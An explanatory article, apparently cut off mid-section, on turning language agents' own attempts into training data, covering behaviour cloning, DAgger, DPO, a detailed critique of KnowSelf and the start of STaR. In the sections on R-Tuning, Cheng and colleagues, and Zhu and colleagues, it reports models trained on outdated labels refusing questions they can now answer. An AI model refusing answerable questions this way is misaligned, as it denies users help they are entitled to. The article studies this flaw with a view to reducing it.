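# Constructing supervised training data for language agents from their own attempts

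## How language agents learn from demonstrations, and what their own attempts add

A language agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step it reads an observation and writes an action as text, until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Such agents shop on websites, repair software and do chores in simulated houses. Researchers usually train them to reproduce demonstrations, which are records of a competent actor doing the task. Good demonstrations are expensive, and they cover only what a competent actor does. The agent's own attempts cost less to collect and contain much that demonstrations lack, including the agent's errors, the situations those errors lead to, and sometimes solutions of its own. Researchers have found several ways to turn these attempts into training examples.

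### What a language agent does

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a text simulator of the same name. It has 120 rooms in which an agent carries out six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The paper reports the percentage of tasks the agent completes, separately for rooms seen in training and for new ones.

Suppose the task is to put a hot mug in a cabinet. A good run, written in ALFWorld's sentence templates, might begin with an observation that lists a countertop, a fridge, a microwave and two cabinets in the kitchen. The agent writes `go to countertop 1`, and the next observation lists a mug and a knife there. It then writes `take mug 1 from countertop 1`, `go to microwave 1` and `heat mug 1 with microwave 1`, and the simulator confirms the result of each action in a short sentence. The agent goes to cabinet 1, which is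 closed, opens it, and puts the mug inside. If it had tried to take the mug from across the room, the simulator would have returned only "Nothing happens."

At each step, the agent reads the *history* (the task, its actions so far and the observations that followed them) and chooses an action. The full sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. The *expert* supplies the behaviour to copy. It may be a person, a stronger model or, as in ALFWorld, a program that splits the task into subgoals (find the mug, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and works through them. The expert's action at a given history is the *reference action*, which some papers call the gold action. An *untrained agent* is a general-purpose language model that has not been fine-tuned on the task, although it has learned enough about kitchens from its earlier training to make a reasonable attempt at a task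 like this one.

WebShop (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), one of two other environments that recur in this research, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets a request, such as black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather under 90 dollars, and has to search, pick options and buy. The purchase earns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well it matches the requested attributes, options, price and type of product. The task score is 100 times the average reward, and the success rate is the share of attempts that earn a reward of 1.

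SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI and 93 software developers selected them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024) from the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The agent edits the project's code without seeing the tests. Its score is the percentage of problems for which the edited code passes both the tests that failed because of the original bug and the tests that already passed.

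High scores on this last benchmark are now much less informative. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave the best result at that time as 80.9 percent, and reported that leading models could recite details of some tasks from memory. OpenAI's reviewers also found serious faults in 59.4 percent of 138 hard tasks. Those faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, while Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated 5 to 10 percent. These problems have less effect on a comparison between two ways of training the same base model, because both versions start with the same memorised material and face the same bad tests.

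### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning turns every step of every expert trajectory into a separate exercise: given this history, produce the expert's action. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after history $h$. Training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i),$$

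where the sum runs over all $N$ steps in the expert data. The loss rewards one thing, a high probability for the exact action the expert took. If the model gives that action probability 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Steps on which the model is confidently at odds with the expert therefore dominate. An action is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), and the logarithm of its probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens.

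The formula does not measure whether the task succeeded, and it gives no credit for a different action that would have worked as well. If the kitchen has two countertops and the expert happened to search the first, a model that gives the second a higher probability is penalised. Every history in the sum also comes from an expert trajectory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that an agent trained this way never observes what its other actions would have led to.

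### Covariate shift

After training, each action the agent takes helps determine the next history. Suppose it writes `take mug 1 from countertop 1` while still standing at the fridge. The history now ends in "Nothing happens", which rarely appears in competent demonstrations. The training data doesn't show the agent what to do next, so it is more likely to make a second error, which takes it further from anything the expert did. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent reaches is called *covariate shift*. Shridhar and colleagues observed this in ALFWorld, where an agent that always wrote its most probable action would repeat the same failed action over and over because the failure message gave it no new information.

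Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the cloned agent departs from the expert at a history the expert would reach, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The agent has $T$ occasions to make its first slip, each with probability of at most about $\epsilon$. After the slip there is no guarantee at all, and it may pay the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are up to $T$. Multiplying these gives

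$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

with $J(\pi)$ the agent's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's. An error rate of 1 percent over 50 steps allows an extra cost of 25, half of the maximum, and a task twice as long allows four times the damage. There are problems on which a cloned agent does as badly as the bound permits. Most household tasks are kinder, since a trip to the wrong cabinet need cost only a step or two.

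### DAgger

The remedy of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is to collect the expert's advice in the places where the learner ends up. They named the procedure DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation. It runs in a loop:

1. Train an agent on expert demonstrations.
2. Let that agent attempt tasks, and record every history it reaches.
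3. Ask the expert which action it would take at each of those histories.
4. Add these pairs of history and expert action to all the data so far, and retrain on the whole.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the version that does best on held-out tasks.

In step 2 the agent's own action takes effect, even when it is a bad one, and the expert's answer serves only as the training target. After the failed attempt to grab the mug from the fridge, the expert would answer `go to countertop 1`, which adds an example of recovering from that mistake to the data. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some of the turns in early rounds, because a poor first agent reaches situations that a better one will never encounter.

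This changes the arithmetic because $\epsilon$ now measures disagreement at the learner's own histories. Imagine an agent that acts for $t$ steps and then hands over to the expert, and compare it with one that hands over a step earlier. The two can differ only in that single step. They choose differently with probability $\epsilon$, and when they do, the extra cost is at most some amount $u$, given that the expert handles the rest. Adding up $T$ such comparisons, from an agent that hands over at once to one that never does, gives an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows in proportion to $T$. With $u = 2$ and the earlier figures, that is 1 instead of 25. (The two error rates need not be equal. The learner's histories are more varied than the expert's, and a model may fit them less well.)

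The improvement over the quadratic bound depends on $u$ being small, meaning that the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, even a perfect expert may be unable to recover, and then $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The method also needs an expert who can choose the next action after any history, thousands of times. A program or a stronger model can do that (Li and colleagues tried a stronger model for software agents in 2026), but a person soon finds it tedious.

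Later theory has weakened the case against cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how performance depends on the number of demonstrations when the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss in the formula above. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour. Under these assumptions, the performance lost to imperfect cloning grows only linearly with the length of the task, and querying the expert online brings no general improvement without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned agent worse relative to the expert.

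A language agent meets two of the conditions, since it uses one set of parameters throughout and usually trains on this loss. The others are less certain to hold. A small model may be unable to represent a much stronger expert, and an expert that is itself a language model often picks its actions with some randomness. Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can return with such an expert unless mistakes are recoverable. They also expect online methods to have benefits that the existing theory is too coarse to describe.

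ALFWorld (Shridhar et al.) compares cloning with DAgger by training the same small network each way with the same rule-based expert. The cloned agent completed 10 percent of tasks in familiar rooms and 9 percent in new ones, while the DAgger agent completed 19 and 22 percent. These figures come from the best of eight training runs, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Letting the agent try its next most probable actions when an action failed helped more than DAgger had, raising the figures to 40 and 37 percent. This suggests that many of the failures came from getting stuck.

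### Rejection sampling and preference pairs

DAgger takes only the histories from the agent's attempts and has the expert choose the actions, while rejection sampling takes the actions from the attempts as well. Rejection sampling draws several attempts at each task, discards those that fail a check, and fine-tunes on the rest with the same loss as behaviour cloning. In ALFWorld the check is whether the mug ends up hot and in the cabinet; for software it is usually a set of tests. The attempts may come from the expert, as in the baseline in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), where a stronger model produced the trajectories and the tests filtered them. They may also come from the model being trained, which skews the data towards tasks it can already do. A check on the outcome passes or fails the whole trajectory, so if the agent opened three empty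 drawers before finding the mug in a successful attempt, those actions become training targets too.

Failed attempts need not go to waste if the training method can use a bad example as a bad example. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does this with pairs of responses to the same history, a preferred one $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$. Its loss is

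$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference. The formula subtracts the change for the rejected response from the change for the preferred one, scales the difference by $\beta$, and passes it through $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss is low when the preferred response has become more probable relative to the rejected one. At the start nothing has changed, so $\sigma(0)$ is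 one half and each pair contributes 0.69. If the preferred action then doubles in probability while the rejected one halves, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round affect its parameters most. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without that weighting could make the model degenerate.

The formula comes from an older, more laborious procedure that first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to raise that reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for any given reward has a known form. Rearranging that form expresses the reward through the policy, plus a term that depends only on the history and cancels when both responses share the same history. This condition is somewhat restrictive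 for agents, because two attempts at the same task stop sharing a history as soon as their actions or observations differ.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the preferred and rejected actions' log-probabilities. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred action becomes less probable, provided the rejected action's log-probability drops further.

### Four things an attempt can supply

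Suppose the agent is at the countertop with the mug in front of it, and it writes `go to microwave 1` when the reference action was to pick up the mug. We can get four things from such an attempt.

The first is a measure of ability. If the agent produces the reference action in only two samples out of ten, the step is hard for it, and one can treat that step differently in training without using the agent's text. The second is a wrong action to contrast with the right one. Here `take mug 1 from countertop 1` is preferred and `go to microwave 1` is rejected. The third is a situation the expert was never in, since the agent is now at the microwave with empty hands. One can ask the expert what to do there or train on what the environment returned. The fourth is a target to imitate. This attempt doesn't provide one yet, but it may if the agent goes back for the mug and completes the task.

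These uses need different kinds of outside help. Measuring the agent's ability requires a reference action or a check on the outcome. Contrasting its action with the expert's requires some reason to believe the agent's was worse. A difference from the reference is weak evidence of this, since an agent that opens the second cabinet where the expert opened the first has done nothing wrong. A new situation is useful only if an expert is willing to comment on it or the agent can safely try the action in the environment. The agent's own attempts can supply training targets only for tasks where it succeeds at least once, which excludes the tasks where a demonstration would be most useful.

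## KnowSelf: labelling each step by whether the agent can match the reference action

An agent's attempt can guide training even when little of its text ends up in the data. The demonstration can stay unchanged at steps where the agent already knows what to do, and the training examples for other steps can include some help. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called KnowSelf based on this idea. KnowSelf goes through expert demonstrations step by step and tests whether an untrained agent finds the reference action on its first try, its second, or not at all. It then uses the results to construct examples that teach the agent to act at once, reconsider, or ask for a written rule.

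### Earlier labels for factual questions

Labels of this kind began in work on factual questions, where the aim was to stop models from inventing answers. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They always kept the correct answer as the target, but added "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Models fine-tuned this way did better than models with ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons on single datasets, which measured how well a model gave its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

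Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. The training target was one of the model's own correct answers for a known question and a fixed refusal sentence for any other. By this standard, Llama-2-7b-chat knew 45 percent of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it answered only 29 percent of the questions correctly and refused 19 percent that it had known before.

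The labels worked best when they came from the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues counted a response as truthful if it answered correctly or refused a question the model didn't know the answer to. Training on the model's own labels gave 74.8 percent truthful responses, while labels from two other models gave 69.0 and 61.9 percent. Those two datasets also contained more refusals, which accounts for some of the drop.

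Later work has kept the approach but changed the training target. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) always uses the correct answer as the target, and adds an "I don't know" marker after it only if the model shows no knowledge of that answer.

### How KnowSelf labels a step

KnowSelf applies the same test to actions. The demonstrations are 2,851 household trajectories for ALFWorld and 1,598 shopping trajectories for WebShop, and the agents are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it (Llama-8B and Gemma-2B below). At each step of a demonstration, let $h$ be the history and $a^*$ the reference action. The procedure is as follows:

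1. Show $h$ to the untrained agent and let it propose an action $a^p$. If $a^p = a^*$, label the step *fast thinking*.
2. If the two differ, tell the agent that its action was wrong and ask it to think again. It writes some reasoning $c$ and a revised action $a^r$. If $a^r = a^*$, label the step *slow thinking*.
3. If $a^r$ differs from $a^*$ as well, label the step *knowledgeable thinking* and pick a relevant rule $k$ from a small collection of written advice.
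4. Go on to the next step of the demonstration, whatever the agent proposed.

Qiao and colleagues describe the data as "self-explored trajectories", but the simulator never carries out the agent's proposals. Every history comes from the expert.

Each label has its own target text $y$:

$$
y = \begin{cases}
a^* & \text{fast thinking} \\
(a^p,\ \rho,\ c,\ a^*) & \text{slow thinking} \\
(\kappa,\ k,\ a^*) & \text{knowledgeable thinking}
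\end{cases}
$$

$\rho$ marks reflection and $\kappa$ marks knowledge. Both are new tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a pair of tags encloses the reasoning or rule that follows each marker. All three targets end in the reference action, so KnowSelf keeps the whole demonstration, however badly the agent does. The slow-thinking target also contains the agent's first, mistaken action, while the knowledgeable-thinking target contains neither of the agent's proposals.

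Take three consecutive steps from the task of putting a hot mug in a cabinet:

| Situation | Reference action | First proposal | Second proposal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the countertop, with the mug in view | `take mug 1 from countertop 1` | `take mug 1 from countertop 1` | none | fast |
| At the countertop, holding the mug | `go to microwave 1` | `go to cabinet 1` | `go to microwave 1` | slow |
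| At the microwave, holding the mug | `heat mug 1 with microwave 1` | `open microwave 1` | `put mug 1 in/on microwave 1` | knowledgeable |

The target for taking the mug is only that command. The target for the walk to the microwave starts with `go to cabinet 1`, continues with the reflection marker and a sentence such as "The mug is still cold, so I should heat it before I put it away", and ends with `go to microwave 1`. The target for the heating step consists of the knowledge marker, a rule such as "When the agent is at the microwave with the object it has to heat, it should use the heat command directly", and `heat mug 1 with microwave 1`. The agent's own action would have taken the cold mug to the cabinet, but the heating example still begins at the microwave because the expert went there.

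### Where the rules come from

To produce the rules, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, predict the next action from histories in the demonstrations. They collected 36 ALFWorld cases (six per task type) and 20 WebShop cases in which its action differed from the reference. GPT-4o then compared the wrong action with the right one and wrote a general rule about the mistake. Where the right action completed a task, it also wrote down the procedure that had worked. One ALFWorld rule, for tasks with two objects, is that the agent should put down the object it is holding before picking up the other.

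The instructions to GPT-4o forbid mentioning any particular object or place, so that the rules apply across rooms. After merging overlapping rules, GPT-4o kept at most 24 for ALFWorld and 10 for WebShop. Making the rules cost $3.64 for ALFWorld and $2.85 for WebShop.

For each knowledgeable-thinking example, a second large model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the task, the history, the agent's wrong action and the reference action. It explains why the reference action is right and the agent's is wrong, and picks the rule that would have prevented the error.

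### Two stages of training

The first stage is behaviour cloning with $y$ in place of the bare expert action.

For the second stage, the newly trained agent tries the training steps again, and each output $y^-$ that contains a wrong action becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is the original target $y$. The loss combines DPO, which raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a second cloning term:

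$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)}{|y|}\right].$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the target in tokens, and Qiao and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and DPO's $\beta = 0.5$. DPO on its own allows the probability of the preferred response to fall, and the added term penalises any such fall. Without dividing by the length, training failed to converge.

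DPO has a convenient effect on slow-thinking steps. Suppose that after the first stage the agent, holding the cold mug, writes `go to cabinet 1` and stops. The preferred target starts with exactly the same command. The log-probability of that shared opening appears on both sides of the subtraction in the DPO loss and cancels, which leaves

$$\log \pi_\theta(\rho, c, a^* \mid h, a^p) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{stop} \mid h, a^p),$$

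together with the matching terms for the reference model. The comparison is now between reconsidering the action and accepting it, and this is the decision the agent has to learn. The cancellation depends on both responses having the same history, as they do in the published loss. The instructions on GitHub's *KnowSelf* page describe the pairs less exactly, as failed trajectories matched with the corresponding demonstrations.

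The trained agent has three options at each step. It can write an action and stop, and the simulator then carries out the action. It can write an action followed by the reflection marker, reason about the action, and write another, in which case only the revised action takes effect and enters the history. Or it can start with the knowledge marker. DeepSeek-V3 then chooses a rule, this time without the reference action, and the agent reads the rule before acting. Unlike when it reflects, the agent must ask for a rule before it has a first attempt to inspect.

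### Results on household tasks and shopping

Qiao and colleagues compared KnowSelf with three other trained agents. ETO adds a round of DPO on the agent's failed attempts and uses no written knowledge. KnowAgent and WKM use knowledge at every step. KnowAgent's knowledge comes from people, and WKM's comes from a separately trained model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and the task score in WebShop.

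| | ALFWorld, Llama-8B | ALFWorld, Gemma-2B | WebShop, Llama-8B | WebShop, Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 78.36 | 71.64 | 63.93 | 61.78 |
| KnowAgent | 75.37 | 73.88 | 61.82 | 60.05 |
| WKM | 77.61 | 76.12 | not given | not given |
| KnowSelf | 84.33 | 79.85 | 67.14 | 63.65 |
| Steps on which KnowSelf used a rule (%) | 15.01 | 26.41 | 17.12 | 21.73 |

KnowSelf leads in all four columns. The weaker Gemma-2B asks for rules more often than Llama-8B, as expected if the requests depend on ability.

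KnowSelf's lead on ALFWorld amounts to a few tasks. Llama-8B completed 113 of the 134 test tasks with KnowSelf, 105 with ETO and 104 with WKM. If the KnowSelf and ETO agents had faced separate random samples of 134 tasks, a gap of at least eight tasks would arise by chance about one time in five. They faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more decisive. Much of the lead also comes from one type of task. KnowSelf completed 18 of the 21 tasks that involve cooling an object, while ETO and WKM completed 13 each. ETO did better on the 18 tasks that involve examining something under a lamp, completing 16 to KnowSelf's 14. KnowSelf's repeated lead across two models and two environments is stronger evidence of a real improvement than any single gap.

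Training made a large difference compared with instructions alone. Given two worked examples and no training, Llama-8B completed 27.61 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. A prompt that explained when to reflect and when to ask for a rule raised this to 42.54 percent, but the same prompt lowered Gemma-2B's score from 8.96 to 6.72. (The trained agents had also studied thousands of demonstrations, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.)

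Qiao and colleagues then removed parts of the method. With both models, an agent that could reflect but not ask for rules did better than one that could ask for rules but not reflect. Supplying a rule at every step was worse than supplying one on request, and with Gemma-2B it was even worse than removing reflection. It appears that the agents could correct many of their errors themselves, and that an irrelevant rule can do harm.

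The two stages contribute unequally:

| Training of Llama-8B | ALFWorld tasks completed (%) | Out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 79.85 | 107 |
| Second stage only | 74.63 | 100 |
| Supervised stage, then plain DPO | 75.37 | 101 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with the cloning term | 84.33 | 113 |

With the supervised stage alone, KnowSelf is two tasks ahead of ETO. The other six tasks of its lead come from the second stage, and only when a cloning term is added to the DPO loss. Plain DPO made the agent six tasks worse than having no second stage. Much of KnowSelf's advantage may therefore come from the form of the preference training. Separating this effect from that of the step labels would require giving ETO the same cloning term, or training on unlabelled demonstrations with KnowSelf's second stage.

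### New types of task, and the share of labelled data

In one experiment, the agents trained only on ALFWorld's tasks of placing, cleaning and examining objects, and were then tested on heating an object, cooling an object and placing two objects. ETO completed one of the 17 two-object tasks (5.88 percent) and none of the heating or cooling tasks. KnowAgent completed none of the three types. KnowSelf beat both, and it also beat Reflexion on all three types. Reflexion doesn't train the model, but lets it retry a task up to five times with written notes on its failures.

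The absolute success rates were low, and the chart of results goes up only to about 15 percent. This suggests that the agent was Gemma-2B, because Llama-8B with Reflexion completed 64 percent of the cooling tasks in the main experiment. Gemma-2B with Reflexion had completed 9.5 percent of the cooling tasks and none of the heating or two-object tasks, which is a low baseline. The result is better evidence that KnowSelf preserves some of the model's general competence than that it produces a capable agent for new tasks. Qiao and colleagues also made the main collection of rules from all six types of task, and if they used it here, the agent had access to advice about tasks that were missing from its training.

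Qiao and colleagues also varied the share of training data that carried labels, replacing some of the labelled data with ordinary demonstrations while keeping the total size fixed. When the labelled share fell below 40 percent, performance fluctuated or declined for both models. The researchers suggested that a model's ability to judge its situation might emerge only above a threshold like this.

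A simpler explanation may be that the unlabelled examples in a diluted dataset contradict the labelled ones. In an ordinary demonstration, the target for a step that the agent finds hard is the bare reference action, exactly as it is for a fast-thinking step. If ordinary demonstrations make up most of the data, most hard steps carry no marker, and the agent learns to produce one only rarely at such steps. If this is right, labelling the ordinary demonstrations too could fix the problem. With 134 test tasks, some of the fluctuation could also be noise.

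### What a failed match measures

KnowSelf treats any departure from the reference action as an error. This is often too strict in ALFWorld, because several of the commands available at a typical step may be equally sensible. *HeMeR* (2026), a paper on memory for household agents, reports about 30 available commands per step.

Suppose the mug could be in any of six closed drawers, and the expert happened to open the third. An agent that doesn't know which drawer is right has a 1/6 chance of matching the expert on its first try. If it avoids the drawer it has just tried, its chance of matching on the second try is also 1/6 overall, and its chance of failing both times is 4/6. The same harmless guess can therefore receive any of the three labels, and two times out of three the agent will learn from the data to ask for a rule, which can't help because the rules aren't allowed to name particular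 places.

The prompt for the second try makes this worse by telling the agent that something is wrong with its action and that the action "was not actually executed successfully". This is false for a drawer that would have opened without trouble. It is also a hint, because the agent can get the slow-thinking label by eliminating one option without reflecting. The agent then has to explain a mistake it didn't make, and this explanation becomes a training target. DeepSeek-V3 likewise sometimes has to explain why an acceptable action was wrong.

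Steps with a single sensible action don't have this defect. When the agent is at the microwave holding the mug it has to heat, proposing to walk away is a mistake. The share of mislabelled steps depends on how much of a task is searching, and the published results don't separate search steps from other steps.

One alternative is to judge the action on its merits. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) does this with two critic models for agents that operate graphical interfaces. One checks whether a step fits the plan and the other checks whether the agent executed it correctly, and only steps that pass both checks enter the data. The critics can accept a sensible action that no demonstration contains, but their errors enter the labels.

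KnowSelf also bases each label on a single first attempt, with sampling turned off. An agent that would find the right action nine times in ten can therefore get the same label as one that would find it half the time. Cheng and colleagues' ten samples distinguish such cases. *SAKE* (2026), which teaches a model when to search for information about people and things in images, also uses repeated attempts. If the model never gets an example right, the label is to search. Examples that it gets right only some of the time get no fixed label, and the model learns whether to search on them later, through reinforcement learning.

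The trained agent also may not assess its own ability at all. It might just learn that certain kinds of step, such as heating, usually come with a knowledge marker. Qiao and colleagues traced the probability of the marker through the network and found that it rises only in the last few layers, but this doesn't reveal what the decision depends on. Training Llama-8B and Gemma-2B on each other's labels would be more informative. If each agent did equally well with the other's labels, the labels would reflect the general difficulty of a step more than the ability of a particular model. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) surveys studies that separate whether an agent correctly judges that it needs a tool from whether it then acts on that judgement. KnowSelf's marker combines the two, because the agent requests knowledge by writing the marker.

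### The agent's own mistake as a training target

The loss for a slow-thinking step covers the whole target, including the mistaken first action:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^p \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(\rho, c, a^* \mid h, a^p).$$

The term $-\log \pi_\theta(a^p \mid h)$ trains the agent to propose taking the cold mug to the cabinet. This is harmless as long as reflection always follows, because the first proposal never reaches the simulator. But suppose training makes the agent write the wrong action in nine out of ten situations like this one, and it fails to reflect in a fifth of those cases. The wrong action then takes effect 18 percent of the time. Plain cloning would do better if it could bring the error rate below 18 percent. The slow-thinking target helps only where noticing a mistake is easier for the agent than avoiding it.

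The obvious remedy is to keep the mistake in the text but exclude it from the loss. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a closely related method. As the agent acts in the environment, a stronger model marks its wrong steps and writes a reflection and a corrected action after each. The agent then trains on these trajectories with no loss on the wrong steps.

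Removing this mask lowered the average reward on WebShop from 0.618 to 0.595. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments, the reward fell from 0.664 to 0.620 on familiar tasks and from 0.660 to 0.576 on new ones. In ALFWorld, it stayed at 0.719 in new rooms and rose from 0.716 to 0.816 in familiar ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do less harm in ALFWorld than in the other environments. If so, KnowSelf's ALFWorld results are a poor guide to how much its unmasked mistakes would reduce performance elsewhere.

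More recent methods also exclude mistakes from the loss. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite images, and *Reflective Recovery* (2026), on reasoning problems, both keep the error in the context and train the model on the recovery. KnowSelf could do the same with small changes to its first stage and to the cloning term in its second.

### Labels that go out of date

KnowSelf measures the agent's ability before training, but training changes that ability. The untrained Llama-8B completed 37 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, and after the supervised stage it completed 107, so many steps it failed at the start must have become easy. An agent that has seen hundreds of examples of the heat command no longer needs a rule against opening the microwave first, but its training targets still include a request for one.

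Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found this problem in models trained to refuse questions they can't answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again on the whole set. The probability it gave to the right answer rose on 69 percent of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Not all of those answers became correct, so the share of outdated labels is lower. A model trained on outdated labels learns to refuse questions it can now answer.

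Their remedy was to do this brief round of training before settling the labels. A question becomes an example of refusal only if the model does badly on it before this training and worse after it. They also select examples by how consistent the model's answers are, and the two measures together reduced unnecessary refusals.

An outdated label does less harm in KnowSelf. The agent spends some time on a rule it doesn't need, and sometimes the rule misleads it, but it still attempts the task. The second stage doesn't correct outdated labels. It collects new mistakes from the partly trained agent, but the preferred responses are still the original targets with their original labels. If the agent now finds the right action unaided at a step labelled as needing a rule, there is no mistake to build a preference pair from. When that step does appear in a pair, the cloning term still favours requesting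 the rule. Qiao and colleagues could instead repeat the labelling after the supervised stage, which would require another pass through the demonstrations.

In *Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses one of four depths of thinking at each step, from an immediate response to a comparison of several possible plans. Supervised training assigns the depths at random, so that the agent learns to write each kind without preferring any. Reinforcement learning then uses the agent's current attempts. For each step of a successful attempt, the agent writes thoughts at all four depths, and the depth that makes the chosen action most probable earns the most credit. Steps have no fixed difficulty labels, because the assessment changes as the agent does. The assessment requires a successful attempt instead of a match with an expert.

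With this method, Llama-3.1-8B completed 91.5 percent of 200 ALFWorld tasks. That figure isn't comparable with KnowSelf's 84.33 percent because the tests differ. ETO scored 65.0 percent in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 78.36 percent in Qiao and colleagues'. Another of Yang and colleagues' results is more relevant to fixed labels. When GPT-4o chose the depths for the supervised stage, a Qwen2.5-7B agent still used a single depth at 92 percent of steps after reinforcement learning, and completed 87.5 percent of tasks instead of 92.5 percent. A bias in the initial labels can evidently persist through reinforcement learning.

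### Differences between training and use

KnowSelf tests the agent only on histories from the demonstrations, so it does little to reduce covariate shift. The agent learns to reconsider a proposed action before it takes effect, but learns little about what to do after a mistake, when reflection would be especially useful, such as when the cold mug is already in the cabinet or the simulator has just returned "Nothing happens".

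In Chen and colleagues' method, the wrong actions do take effect, and the agent trains on recovering from the results. When they replaced half of the demonstrations with 708 corrected trajectories, a Llama-2 agent's average reward across all the tests was 0.672, compared with 0.636 for training on the full set of demonstrations. In ALFWorld's new rooms, its average reward rose from 0.652 to 0.719. The drawback is that a model with 110 billion parameters has to supervise every step of the attempts.

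The choice of rules also differs between training and use. In training, DeepSeek-V3 is given the reference action and picks the rule that best explains it, so the agent learns that the rule after a knowledge marker points to the right action. In use, DeepSeek-V3 has to infer from the history which rule the agent needs. It will sometimes choose badly, and the agent has not been trained to ignore a rule that doesn't fit.

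The comparison with ETO is also uneven, because KnowSelf can consult a far larger model during the test and ETO cannot. In WebShop, the larger model also receives handwritten instructions to guide the agent through options such as colour and size one by one, and to accept near matches such as baby blue for blue.

Further tests weaken this objection for ALFWorld. Qiao and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Sentence-BERT, a small text-matching model they had trained to find the right rule for a history. The success rate rose from 84.33 to 87.31 percent, a gain of four tasks, compared with 85.82 percent when GPT-4o chose the rules. The agent therefore doesn't need a large model at test time. They kept DeepSeek-V3 because Sentence-BERT would need retraining for every new type of task.

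## STaR: keeping only the attempts that match

KnowSelf keeps every step of a demonstration, including those the agent gets wrong. A simpler rule is to let the model attempt problems and train it only on the attempts whose results match the reference. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this rule to teach a language model to reason in writing before it answers. Much agent training now uses the same rule, which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a standard recipe of rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning.

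### The original method

In 2022, researchers knew that models often answered better after writing out their reasoning, but most datasets contained only questions and answers. STaR starts with such a dataset and about ten worked examples that include reasoning. It then runs in a loop:

1. Show the model the worked examples and a question, and let it write its reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer is correct, keep the reasoning.
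3. If the answer is wrong, mark the correct answer in the question and let the model try again. Keep the new reasoning if it arrives at that answer, and delete the mark.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

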